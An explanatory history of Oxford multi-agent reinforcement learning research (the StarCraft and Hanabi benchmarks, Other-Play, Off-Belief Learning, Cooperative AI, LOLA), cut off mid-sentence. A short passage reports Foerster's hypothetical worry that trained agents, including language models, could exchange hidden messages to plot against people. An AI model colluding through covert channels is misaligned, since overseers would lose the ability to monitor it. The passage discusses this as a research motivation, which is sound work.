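# How Oxford's multi-agent learning researchers came to present their work as AI safety

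## The Oxford groups and the games they used as tests

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several artificial agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, where each agent's best action depends on what the others do. In 2019 researchers with ties to the University of Oxford helped create two benchmarks for it, which are fixed sets of scored tasks that let people compare methods. One, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, consists of small battles from the video game StarCraft II, and the other uses the cooperative card game Hanabi. Both measure how well agents with a shared goal work together.

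After 2020 some of the same people began to present their work as a contribution to AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing harm. They may have started new research, renamed old research, or done some of both. To tell which, one has to know what the old research was and what its authors thought it was for.

### The people and their groups

Shimon Whiteson, a computer scientist who specialises in reinforcement learning, joined Oxford in 2015 after eight years at the University of Amsterdam, according to the website of his group, the Whiteson Research Lab (WhiRL). He names robotics and video games there as applications of his research. In 2019 the self-driving car company Waymo bought his spin-out, Latent Logic, and he holds a research post at Waymo alongside his Oxford professorship. The doctoral students on WhiRL's member list include Jakob Foerster, Christian Schroeder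 de Witt, Tabish Rashid and Greg Farquhar, who all co-authored the StarCraft benchmark.

Philip Torr came to the subject from computer vision. According to the University of Oxford's *Philip Torr* page, he took his doctorate at Oxford, worked for Microsoft Research and held a chair at Oxford Brookes University, then returned to the University of Oxford in 2013 as a full professor and set up the Torr Vision Group. He too is an author of the StarCraft paper.

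Foerster wrote his doctorate under Whiteson and interned at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind during that time (Strawn, 2022, *Learning for Collaboration, Not Competition with Jakob Foerster*). He then worked at Facebook AI Research in California. According to the University of Oxford's *Jakob Foerster* page, he returned in the autumn of 2021, joining the engineering department rather than computer science. There he founded the Foerster Lab for AI Research (FLAIR).

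Schroeder de Witt links all of these groups. He was Whiteson's student and the third-named author of the StarCraft paper, and he became FLAIR's first postdoctoral researcher on a grant that the Cooperative AI Foundation dates to 2021–2023. The listing for his January 2024 talk at Wolfson College, *Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2024), put him under the Torr group's initials and included the StarCraft benchmark among the achievements in his biography. He now runs his own group, the Oxford Witt Lab, which works on trustworthy AI and in particular "multi-agent security", according to the University of Oxford's *Christian Schroeder de Witt* page. The groups were still connected in June 2026, when the University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI research lab* (2026) announced a government-backed laboratory with both Foerster and Whiteson on the team behind it.

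### How a team of agents learns

In single-agent reinforcement learning, the agent repeatedly receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment then changes and returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy assigns a probability to each available action based on what the agent has observed so far. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so training uses the rewards to adjust the policy so that the total reward tends to rise.

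That total usually discounts the future. From time $t$ the agent tries to maximise the expected value of

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The StarCraft experiments used 0.99, at which a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of its face value.

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) models a team using a standard formalism called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. The environment has a true state $s$, which no agent sees in full. Each of $n$ agents gets its own partial observation and chooses an action from a set $U$ based on its own history of observations and actions. These choices form a joint action $\mathbf{u}$, which together with the state determines the probabilities of the next state. The most important feature for the rest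 of this history is that all the agents share a single reward, $r(s,\mathbf{u})$, so none can gain at a teammate's expense.

Agents that share a reward have no conflicting goals, but learning to work together is still hard. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the size of the team, so five agents with ten options each have 100,000 combinations. When the team wins, the reward does not show whose action helped. And because all the agents are learning at once, each agent's environment keeps changing as its teammates change their behavior.

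The usual remedy is to train the agents together and have them act separately. During training in a simulator, the learning algorithm can use the full state and every agent's observations. After training, each agent uses only its own history. In QMIX, an algorithm of this kind from Whiteson's group, each agent has a network that estimates the value of its own possible actions. During training, a second network mixes these estimates into one value for the team, and the algorithm uses the shared reward to correct that value. The mixing weights cannot be negative, so a higher estimate for one agent never lowers the estimate for the team. Each agent can therefore take the action it rates highest, without communicating with the others, and the resulting joint action also has the highest combined estimate.

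### The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge

A full game of StarCraft II involves building an economy and raising armies. Most earlier AI work on the game used one controller to move every unit. Samvelyan and colleagues kept only the close control of units in battle and gave each unit its own agent.

An agent sees a circle of radius nine around its unit but can shoot only within a radius of six, so it has to move into range before it fires. Within the circle, it receives the distance, relative position, health, shield and type of each unit, along with some features of the terrain. It cannot tell a teammate outside this circle from a dead one. The agent can move in four directions, attack a particular enemy in range, or stop; medical units heal instead of attacking. The designers switched off the game's automatic return of fire for the learning side so that agents would have to learn when to shoot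 back.

The game's own hand-written script controls the enemy army, which does not learn, and sends it to attack at the start. A battle ends when one side has no units left or time runs out, and running out of time counts as a defeat. Some of the fourteen battles are even, such as three Stalkers and five Zealots against the same. In others the learners start outnumbered or need a specific trick. Three Stalkers can beat five Zealots only by "kiting", which means shooting while retreating so that the enemy gives chase without landing blows. Six Zealots facing 24 Zerglings have to block a narrow passage together.

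During training, the agents by default earn reward for damage dealt, plus 10 for each kill and 200 for victory, all scaled so that a perfect battle yields about 20. The published score is the win rate, the percentage of test battles the agents won. To measure it, the experimenters paused training every 10,000 steps and ran 32 test battles with random exploration turned off. They recommended reporting the median over several independent training runs and used five themselves.

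The final win rates, in per cent, for six of the fourteen battles show the range of results. "Independent" agents each learn with no joint value. VDN is a simpler relative of QMIX that adds the agents' estimates together. The fixed rule sends the whole team against the nearest enemy.

| Battle | Independent | VDN | QMIX | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots, even sides | 10 | 84 | 97 | 42 |
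| 20 Zerglings and 4 Banelings, even sides | 99 | 94 | 85 | 43 |
| 5 Marines against 6 | 49 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 2 Colossi against 64 Zerglings | 7 | 21 | 58 | 0 |
| 27 Marines against 30 | 0 | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| 6 Zealots against 24 Zerglings | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Learning a joint value helped in most battles, though not in all: in the second row the independent learners came out ahead. Several battles defeated every method, which is what one wants from a new benchmark, since a test that everyone passes cannot rank anybody. (A revised version, SMACv2, came later.)

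To speed up learning, the agents in these experiments shared the parameters of a single network, with a label identifying each agent's unit. In test battles, each agent played alongside the teammates it had trained with, which were nearly copies of it. Researchers call this kind of training or testing self-play. A high win rate therefore shows that agents trained together can coordinate with each other, but the benchmark did not measure how well one of them would play with unfamiliar teammates.

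### Hanabi

Part of the problem in Hanabi is playing with an unfamiliar partner. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed the game as a test for AI in *The Hanabi Challenge*, and described it as a kind of team solitaire for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The players try to build one stack per colour together, in order from 1 to 5. They hold their cards facing outwards, so each player can see every hand except their own.

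On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card. To give a hint, the player uses one of eight shared information tokens and identifies all the cards of one colour or one rank in another player's hand. Discarding a card recovers a token. A played card joins the stack of its colour if it comes next in order; otherwise the team loses one of its three lives. The team scores a point for each card in the stacks, up to 25, but scores zero if it loses all three lives.

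Players don't have enough hints to tell each other everything about their cards. The team starts with eight hint tokens and can recover at most 17 by discarding and four more by completing stacks, so a game allows at most 29 hints. The team has 25 cards to play, and a player needs to know both the colour and the rank of a card to identify it fully. Good players make up the shortfall by inferring extra information from each other's choices.

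Bard and colleagues give an example from a four-player game in which three of the players, here called Ana, Ben and Cleo, move in that order. No red card is on the table yet, so the next red card has to be a 1. Ben holds the red 1 and a yellow 1, which is useless because the yellow stack already has a 1. Cleo holds a blue 1 that she could play at once. On her turn, Ana tells Ben which of his cards is red.

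From the hint itself, Ben learns only that his card is red. Three of the ten red cards are 1s, so before he allows for the cards he can see, the chance that his is playable is about three in ten. But he can also consider why Ana used a token on this hint. He can see the blue 1 in Cleo's hand, and a hint about that card would plainly have been useful. Since Ana chose to point out his red card instead, he reasons that her hint must be at least as useful, which is true only if he can play the card now. He concludes that it is a red 1 and plays it. Ana could have pointed out his 1s instead, so her choice of colour also suggests that he holds another 1 which he should not play.

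Experienced players go further with a move called the "finesse". Suppose Ana instead tells Cleo that one of Cleo's cards is a 2. It is the red 2, which can't be played yet, but Cleo will assume it is the playable white 2. Ben sees that Cleo is about to make a mistake, and he reasons that Ana's hint makes sense only if he holds the red 1, probably as his newest card. He plays it, so Cleo's red 2 fits when her turn comes, and one token has put two cards on the table.

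These inferences don't follow from the rules alone. Ben's reasoning is sound only if Ana gives hints for the reasons he supposes. They could instead have agreed that a red hint means "discard your oldest card", and that would have worked just as well between them. An arbitrary shared rule like this, useful only if every partner follows it, is called a convention.

Bard and colleagues set two challenges. In the self-play challenge, the learning process controls every player, and the aim is the highest average score. In the 2019 two-player results, the best learned agent, the Bayesian Action Decoder, averaged 23.92 points, against 22.99 for the best hand-written program. With five players, the best learned agent averaged only 16.80 after training on about 20 billion steps of play, while a hand-written program averaged 24.89. In the ad-hoc team challenge, the agent joins partners it has never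 met. Under the proposed protocol, it watches ten games that those partners played among themselves, then plays one game with them. This is repeated at least a thousand times, with the agent's memory wiped in between. The learned agents of 2019 did poorly with unfamiliar partners, and many pairings scored close to zero.

### What the authors said the tests were for

Samvelyan and colleagues justified their benchmark on methodological grounds. They argued that single-agent research had advanced once researchers shared standard tests, such as a collection of Atari games. Research on cooperative teams had no equivalent, and most papers relied on "one-off toy problems", some of them tuned to the algorithm under study. The motivating applications were self-driving cars, drones, network traffic and energy distribution. They also said they chose cooperation partly because it is easier to score.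 When agents' interests diverge, results depend on which opponents the experimenter picks. A shared reward avoids this problem and still fits the many practical cases in which "a single user that manages a distributed system can specify the overall goal".

Bard and colleagues wanted agents capable of theory of mind, the human habit of explaining what others do by what they believe and intend. They expected such techniques to matter in wider collaborations, "especially those with human partners". Their experiments had no human players, however. They said that recruiting enough people was hard and that online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, so they compared the learned agents with hand-written programs instead.

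The words "safety", "risk" and "alignment" (the usual term for making an AI system's goals match what people want) do not occur in the StarCraft paper. The Hanabi paper doesn't use "safety" or "alignment" either, and it uses "risk" only for a player at risk of discarding a card the team needs, or a program that risks a life on an uncertain play. This is fairly strong evidence that neither paper was presented as safety research, although a word search cannot show what the researchers privately worried about, and benchmark papers tend to stick to their benchmark. The design of the games also supports this conclusion, because teammates who share one reward have no motive to deceive or exploit each other, and the only adversary in either game is a fixed script in StarCraft.

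Hanabi is less of an Oxford benchmark than the StarCraft challenge, eight of whose ten authors gave Oxford as their affiliation. Of the fifteen Hanabi authors, eight were at DeepMind and most of the others were at Google Brain. Foerster, joint first author with DeepMind's Nolan Bard, was the only one from Oxford, and according to a note beside his name he did the work at DeepMind. In the longer run, Oxford gained mostly Foerster himself and the problem he took from Hanabi.

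That problem, which he developed at Facebook, is zero-shot coordination, which means working well with a partner one has never met, with no chance to agree on conventions. His University of Oxford biography, which lists nothing later than 2021, calls it "a crucial step towards human-AI coordination". A newer biography, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Jakob Foerster*, which includes an award from 2023, adds the word "safe", making it "a crucial step towards safe human-AI coordination". The work described is the same in both versions, but one added word is weak evidence, particularly on a governance institute's website, where the wording may reflect the institute's interests as much as his.

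## Playing with partners an agent has never met

Foerster ran into the problem of unfamiliar partners while working on Hanabi. In a 2023 TalkRL podcast interview, *Jakob Foerster on Multi-Agent learning*, he recalled that running the same training algorithm twice could produce two completely incompatible teams. Bard and colleagues measured the effect using the ten best agents from separate runs of one learning method and the best agent from a second method, Rainbow. They averaged each agent's score over 1,000 two-player games with a copy of itself, and over 1,000 with each of the others.

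Every agent averaged at least 20 of the possible 25 points when it played with a copy of itself. The agents did much worse with each other, and some scored close to zero with every partner except their own copy. The results were similar in four-player games, in which one agent joined three copies of another.

Hanabi's scoring rule makes the drop look steeper, because a team that misreads a few hints can lose its third life and with it every point. The proposed challenge lets agents learn from watching their partners' earlier games, but these agents could not, so their scores depended on whether their habits happened to match their partners'.

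The agents' habits mostly did not match. One agent used colour hints to tell its partner that it could probably discard its fourth card. Another used different colours to indicate which card to play. Each code works well between two copies of the same agent, but an agent trained on the second code will misread a hint from the first and play a card it should have discarded. When Bard and colleagues paired their learned agents with a hand-written program called SmartBot, the program crashed because the agents made moves that its author had assumed nobody would make.

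How much separate training runs differ depends on the learning method. Rainbow's runs all arrived at nearly the same strategy, which was to hint mainly by rank, usually to mean that the newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues guessed that Rainbow's very short memory limited it to a few strategies.

Chess and two-player poker do not have this problem. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy (one that neither side can improve on by changing alone) guarantees a minimum result against any opponent. Cooperative games offer no such guarantee, because the value of a strategy depends on what the teammate does. For example, driving on the left and driving on the right both work if everyone does the same, but two drivers who follow different rules may collide.

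Researchers report both a self-play score and a cross-play score, which measures how well agents trained in separate runs play together. A large gap between the two scores means that the agents rely on conventions their own training happened to produce.

### Ten levers

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) defined the problem precisely in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. All four authors worked at Facebook AI Research, and Foerster was joint first author. They imagined several designers who each build an agent for the same game. The designers cannot coordinate the strategies their agents will learn, but they can agree beforehand on a learning rule. Their practical example was self-driving cars from different firms that have to deal with each other in traffic situations none of them has seen before.

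A small game shows why the usual learning rule is a bad choice. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9, but the players score only if they both pull the same one. The levers have no numbers, so the players can tell them apart only by how many points they are worth.

Two agents that train together will settle on one of the nine levers and earn 1 point every time. Another pair, trained separately, will probably settle on a different one. When agents from separate pairs meet, each has in effect picked at random among nine equivalent levers, so they match one time in nine and earn about 0.11 points on average. They would have earned 0.9 for certain if both had pulled the tenth lever. Self-play never leads agents to that lever, because two agents that can rely on each other earn more by choosing one of the nine.

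Other-Play changes what the agent tries to maximise. It uses the symmetries of a game, which are the ways of relabelling its states, actions and observations that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine equal levers is a symmetry. Let $J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$ be the expected total reward when the two players follow policies $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest $J$. Other-Play looks for

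$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\left[J\big(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2)\big)\right]$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries and $\phi$ is one of them, drawn at random with equal probability. The agent has to do well on average with a partner whose policy has gone through a random relabelling.

If the policy is to pull one particular lever of the nine, the expected reward is 1/9, or about 0.11, because after relabelling the partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine. A policy of pulling the 0.9 lever earns 0.9, because that lever is the only one of its kind and no relabelling moves it. Pulling it would remain the better choice until its reward fell to about 0.11.

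Hu and colleagues proved that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other designer cannot do better than to use it too. The proof requires that actions and states have no labels. People usually have labels to rely on. For example, two friends who lose each other in New York may both think of the same landmark. Zero-shot coordination rules out such shared associations, so it is a stricter problem than the one two people normally face.

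Swapping the colours in Hanabi doesn't change the game, so the researchers gave each agent its own random recolouring of the cards during training. A hint that one agent gave about red could then reach its partner as a hint about blue, so a code that depended on particular colours no longer helped. The researchers added Other-Play to an existing self-play method and trained twelve agents of each type, using four network designs and three random seeds. They also tried an extra training task designed for Hanabi, in which the agent learns to predict whether each of its cards is playable or can be discarded.

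| Training | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Existing method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores hardly differ, so they would not have shown the problem on their own. Other-Play helped a lot, but by itself it helped less than the card-prediction exercise, which has nothing to do with symmetry and would not carry over to another task. Other-Play also left some arbitrary codes in place. One of its agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and swapping the colours doesn't change this code because it treats them all alike.

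Hu and colleagues then had 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, each play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. The players knew nothing about either agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The two agents played the same 20 deals, with different human partners on each deal, and the Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 and tied on two.

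This is evidence that the method helps agents play with humans, though it comes from 40 games. The absolute scores were also calculated more leniently than those in the Hanabi paper, because teams kept their points after losing all three lives. That happened in 45 per cent of the games with the Other-Play agent and 85 per cent of those with the self-play agent. Under the published rules, all of those games would have scored zero.

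Hu and colleagues told the program what Hanabi's symmetries were. Any player can see that the colours are interchangeable, but Cui, Hu and colleagues point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) that finding the symmetries of an unfamiliar environment is computationally hard. They instead built a hierarchy of agents in which each level learns to play well with the level below, and got competitive results by training all the levels together. The paper lists Foerster at Oxford and his three co-authors still at Facebook.

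### Learning without secret codes

Unlike Other-Play, published a year earlier, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) needs no list of symmetries. Hu, Lerer and colleagues asked whether an agent can play as well as possible, and expect its partner to do the same, without assuming any shared conventions.

When a partner in Hanabi hints that a card is green, the player knows its color, whatever the reason for the hint. Hu and colleagues call this grounded information. Any further inference, such as that the card is playable, depends on why the partner gave the hint. Off-Belief Learning begins by removing all such inferences.

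The method starts from a policy $\pi_0$ that picks actions completely at random. The learning agent interprets everything that has happened so far as if $\pi_0$ had done it. A random player would have hinted "green" just as readily with any other hand in view, so the choice of hint reveals nothing beyond the colour. When the agent looks ahead, however, it assumes that everyone will play the new policy, $\pi_1$, from now on. The value of a situation is therefore

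$$V(h_i)=\sum_{h} P(h\mid h_i,\pi_0)\,V_1(h)$$

where $h_i$ is what player $i$ has seen and done so far, and the sum runs over every full history $h$ of the game that could lie behind it. $P(h\mid h_i,\pi_0)$ is the probability of that history if all past moves were random, and $V_1(h)$ is the reward to expect from it if all players follow $\pi_1$ afterwards.

Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a small game for two players, Alice and Bob. Alice can see whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. A right guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. She can also end the game, which earns 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess, which earns half a point.

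In self-play, the two agents learn a code for the light and earn 10 points. Some training runs use "on" for a dog and others use it for a cat, so agents from different runs score 10 about half the time and lose 10 otherwise. Under Off-Belief Learning, Bob treats the light as if Alice had set it at random, so he can't use it to identify the animal. A blind guess earns zero on average, so he does better to take the half point for not guessing. Alice's best move is then to remove the barrier, and the team earns 10 points minus a 5-point penalty for removing it. All ten independent runs learned this and scored 5 points with any partner.

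Hu and colleagues could not calculate the values directly because Hanabi has too many possible histories. Instead, they trained a network to guess a player's hidden cards as if all past moves had been random. At each turn, the algorithm draws an imagined hand from this network, applies the agent's chosen action to it and simulates the partner's reply. The agent learns from this simulated result and not the real one, because the real result depends on how the partner actually chose its earlier moves, and agents that learn from that start to develop secret codes.

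The first round produces a level 1 agent, which gives and interprets hints literally. The researchers then repeat the procedure with $\pi_1$ in place of $\pi_0$. The level 2 agent interprets past moves as those of a player who shares useful facts, so it can infer that a card its partner chose to mention is probably worth playing. Level 3 builds on level 2 in the same way. The agents develop conventions again, but in a fixed order and for reasons a person can follow.

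Hu and colleagues also proved that, for a given starting policy and a fixed amount of randomness in the choice of actions, the procedure has only one result. Two laboratories that use the same starting policy and amount of randomness should therefore end up with the same agent. The proof covers games in which players take turns. If two players move at once, the guarantee holds only if the designers first agree on an order for treating the moves.

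The two-player Hanabi results below are averages over five training runs. The last column gives the score when playing with an agent trained to imitate human players from game records on an online board game site.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With the human imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
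| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Agents can score almost 21 points in Hanabi by taking hints literally, so only the points above that require conventions. The gap between self-play and cross-play nearly disappears at level 1 and stays small at level 4. Off-Belief Learning did not score highest with every partner, though. With an agent that hints mostly by rank, level 4 averaged 14.46 points, less than level 2's 15.99 and well below Other-Play's 22.81. Other-Play had an advantage there because the rank-hinting agent had also been trained with Other-Play. With an agent that prefers colour hints, level 4 averaged 21.78 points and Other-Play averaged 4.05.

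### How well cross-play stands in for a stranger

Hu and colleagues tested their Off-Belief Learning agent with one bot that imitates human players, but not with live people. They thought it would probably do much better than Other-Play with real people, and in the TalkRL interview Foerster called its play "extremely human compatible". Both judgements go beyond that test. Hu and colleagues also note that their agents keep to a fixed policy, whereas people adjust to each other and invent conventions during a game.

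Hu and colleagues described high cross-play scores as a necessary condition for playing well with humans, which seems right, but such scores are far from sufficient. The self-play agent in the 2020 human test averaged 20.99 points with agents from other runs of the same design but only 9.15 with people. In the 2021 experiments, Other-Play agents averaged 21.77 in cross-play with each other and 8.55 with the human imitation.

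Cross-play also stands in for play between agents that different teams have built from the same description. Nearly all the research tests one team's code with different random seeds. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), including Foerster, checked whether this shortcut is misleading. They used Yokai, a newer alternative to Hanabi, and wrote 22 versions of Other-Play that differed in details such as the network design and the learning-rate schedule. They trained eight agents with each version and dropped the eleven versions whose agents played badly even with their own partners. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85.

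The difference is well within the margin of error, so the shortcut worked. But one team wrote all 22 versions, and separate firms might interpret a description in ways that no single team would think to try. Wolski and colleagues also note that they covered only one game, one underlying learning algorithm and one coordination method. Their introduction describes the goal as making agents cooperate with humans and other agents they have not met, and it does not mention safety. The introductions to the Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning papers do not mention it either.

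### From card games to safety

Foerster made the link to safety himself in the 2023 interview, and he had two separate reasons for it.

One argument was about helping people. He described a robot assisting a human as a cooperative game in which both share the human's reward, which the robot cannot observe directly. Since nobody can program the human's side of the partnership, a robot trained only with copies of itself may fail as soon as a person takes over one of the roles. On this view, zero-shot coordination is the problem of making a helpful machine work outside the simulator. The argument is sound if the robot is already trying to serve the human's interests, but much of AI safety is about how to make it do so.

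His other reason was that agents trained together can come to pass information in ways their designers never intended. Foerster imagined self-driving cars using their indicators to gossip about people, and said that "it might be an AI safety issue" if AI systems exchanged obscure information among themselves. He suggested that something like Off-Belief Learning could one day keep language models to the literal meaning of their messages, so that they could not use innocent-looking sentences to plot against people.

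In Hanabi, a private code does harm because a newcomer does not understand it, whereas in Foerster's safety example it does harm because the agents understand it and the people watching do not. Off-Belief Learning is relevant to both problems, since it stops agents from attaching private meanings to their actions during training. But it was developed for a game with fixed rules, in which a program can list what each player might be holding and simulate the next move. A conversation between language models has no comparable rules or list of possibilities, and Foerster spoke of applying the method there as a possibility for later.

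### Two cars and an ambulance

The report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) includes this problem under "miscoordination", the failure of agents with the same goal to act together, as one way in which groups of AI systems can go wrong. Foerster led that section, which includes an experiment on driving.

The experimenters trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model that was already old by then, on different driving rules. One copy learned American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. GPT-4, a more capable model, wrote the training examples, and people checked them. In each test, an ambulance came up behind on a simulated two-lane road. GPT-4 Vision described the scene in writing, and each driving model answered with a simple action such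 as "move to right lane". The experimenters counted a test as a failure if conflicting moves blocked the ambulance.

The American and Indian models failed in 31 of 40 simulations, or 77.5 per cent, while two unspecialised copies of GPT-3.5 failed in 2 of 40. The difference is much too large to be chance, but it is not surprising, since the experimenters had trained one model to go right and the other to go left. The unspecialised models were copies of each other, so the baseline was a form of self-play, and Hammond and colleagues do not report how two American-trained models did together. Without that figure, it is unclear how many of the 31 failures came from the clash of rules and how many came from the specialised training making the models worse drivers in general.

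The experiment is weak evidence about real vehicles. Hammond and colleagues call it simple and say it may not reflect cases with complex sensors or continuous control. A real car could also probably detect which country it is in, whereas the experiment as described gave the models no way to look up the local rule or message each other. It is best read as an illustration of how two agents can get in each other's way even when each follows a sensible rule.

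The driving example also doesn't test the remedies. If left and right are interchangeable, the drivers are like people choosing between identical levers with no odd one out, and Other-Play could do no better than a coin toss. On actual roads, traffic law solves the problem by setting a convention that everybody learns in advance.

There is good evidence that agents can fail with unfamiliar partners even when everyone wants the same outcome. Agents trained with several learning methods failed this way in Hanabi, and the games with people also suggest this. It is less certain how much the problem will matter for advanced systems. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating, because when agents share a goal, one can usually announce a plan and the rest can follow it. They think the remaining danger lies mainly in split-second decisions and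 in cases where communication takes too many resources. They are more worried about agents whose goals differ, since greater ability may make those conflicts worse.

Nothing in this research shows that solving zero-shot coordination would make advanced AI safe. An agent that works smoothly with any stranger will also work smoothly with one who means harm. Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning both assume that all the players share a reward, so neither method can correct a machine that is pursuing the wrong goal. Hammond and colleagues point out that several AI systems together can still produce a disaster even when each faithfully serves its own user. Zero-shot coordination could prevent some of those disasters, but only where the users want the same thing.

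## The Cooperative AI agenda and games with conflicting interests

The players in Hanabi and the StarCraft battles share one reward, but the people who use AI systems often want partly different things. For example, two drivers at a junction both want to avoid a crash, but each would also like to go first. Game theorists call this a mixed-motive setting. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues urged AI researchers to spend more time on such settings and proposed a research programme, Cooperative AI, for this work.

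Allan Dafoe, the lead author, was then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. All seven of his co-authors worked at DeepMind, and one also had a post at the University of Waterloo. They wrote the paper for a December 2020 workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. None of them belonged to Whiteson's, Torr's or Foerster's group, so the agenda's link to Oxford was through AI governance research rather than the laboratories that had helped to build the benchmarks.

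### A field named for its purpose

Dafoe and colleagues define Cooperative AI as research that tries to help "individuals, humans and machines, to find ways to improve their joint welfare". This research would include building agents that can cooperate, building tools that help people cooperate with each other, such as translation software, and using AI to study how cooperation works.

Dafoe and colleagues named the field "Cooperative AI" after its goal, just as AI safety and fairness are named after what their researchers hope to achieve. Such names remind everyone what the work is for. Labels such as "multi-agent AI" and "game theory" would have covered much of the same research, but Dafoe and colleagues thought they "don't communicate the social goal". They were openly proposing to present technical work under the name of a social purpose. A researcher on multi-agent learning could accept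 this proposal without changing any experiments, but Dafoe and colleagues hoped for more than a new name. They described the field as a bet that people in AI, economics, political science and biology would have productive conversations that they were not yet having.

They also tried to limit what the term covered, warning that without a precise scope it might become an "amorphous cloud of meaning" that included "aligned AI, trustworthy AI, and beneficial AI". They listed cooperation and safety as separate goals.

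Dafoe and colleagues distinguish two kinds of problem by how many people's wishes count. In a vertical problem, one person (the principal) has a machine that acts on their behalf, and the task is to make the machine's preferences match that person's intentions. Alignment research works on this kind of problem. In a horizontal problem, several principals need an arrangement that suits all of them. Cooperative AI takes everybody's preferences as given and works mainly on horizontal problems. Dafoe and colleagues consider the two kinds of work complementary, and think society needs both to avoid outcomes that harm people. But on their account, a researcher who moves from team games to Cooperative AI has not begun to work on alignment, and someone who presents the new work as AI safety is using the term more loosely than Dafoe and colleagues did.

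Most situations leave some room for cooperation. There are 144 distinct games in which two players have two options each and rank the possible outcomes, and in the great majority the players' interests overlap at least a little. Yet the most famous successes of multi-agent AI, in chess, Go and poker, came in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Dafoe and colleagues measured this imbalance by counting citations, using keywords as a rough proxy for the kind of game each paper studied. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, 10 to 15 per cent of citations of multi-agent work went to research on purely conflicting interests, compared with 2 per cent in economics and 4 per cent in other multi-agent research.

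By 2020 researchers were turning to games of pure common interest, and Dafoe and colleagues gave Hanabi as an example. They thought such games should stay on the agenda, but wanted mixed-motive research as well, because trust and deception only become problems when players can gain at each other's expense. They credited the computer scientist Sarit Kraus with arguing for mixed-motive research in 1997.

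### What agents need in order to cooperate

The bulk of the agenda deals with four capabilities: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Dafoe and colleagues explain them with small games.

Suppose two researchers separately choose which of two problems to work on. One strongly prefers the first problem, while the other will enjoy either as long as they work together. If the flexible researcher understands the colleague's preference, both choose the first problem. Otherwise, the flexible researcher may choose the second and end up working alone.

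In the stag hunt, two hunters who go after a stag together get 1 point each. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 0 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone loses 1.2. Both would rather have the stag, but even if they know this about each other, each may settle for a hare for fear that the other will do the same. Communication solves this, because if one hunter says "stag" and the other believes it, neither has any reason to do anything else.

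Talk is less useful in the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If one announces that she will not turn, the other can pretend not to have heard, so she needs a way to commit herself that he cannot ignore. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other whatever the other does, so a simple promise to cooperate gives the other no reason to cooperate. A conditional commitment works better. If one player can bind herself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other's best choice is to cooperate too.

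Institutions supply the rules and habits that make such commitments possible. They include conventions, norms that people enforce through disapproval, and formal arrangements such as contracts. An institution can also change the game. If players know they will meet again, they can reward or punish each other's last move, which makes cooperation possible in a prisoner's dilemma.

The Oxford work on unfamiliar partners fits under understanding and communication in the Cooperative AI agenda. Dafoe and colleagues cite the use of symmetries, the idea behind Other-Play, as one way to build common ground between people and machines. The Oxford work contributes little to the study of commitment, because partners who share a reward have no motive to break a promise.

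### Looking one learning step ahead

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a method for mixed-motive games, three years before the agenda appeared. Foerster did the work at OpenAI while he was a student at Oxford, and Whiteson was a co-author. LOLA started what researchers now call opponent shaping, which means choosing actions based partly on how they will change what another agent learns. The "opponent" can be any other agent, including a cooperative one.

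Let $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ stand for the numbers that determine two agents' policies, and let $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$ and $V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)$ be the total reward that each agent can expect. An ordinary learner, which Foerster and colleagues call "naive", treats the other agent's policy as a fixed part of the environment. At each learning step, it changes its own policy in the direction that raises its own $V$ fastest. A LOLA agent maximises a different quantity:

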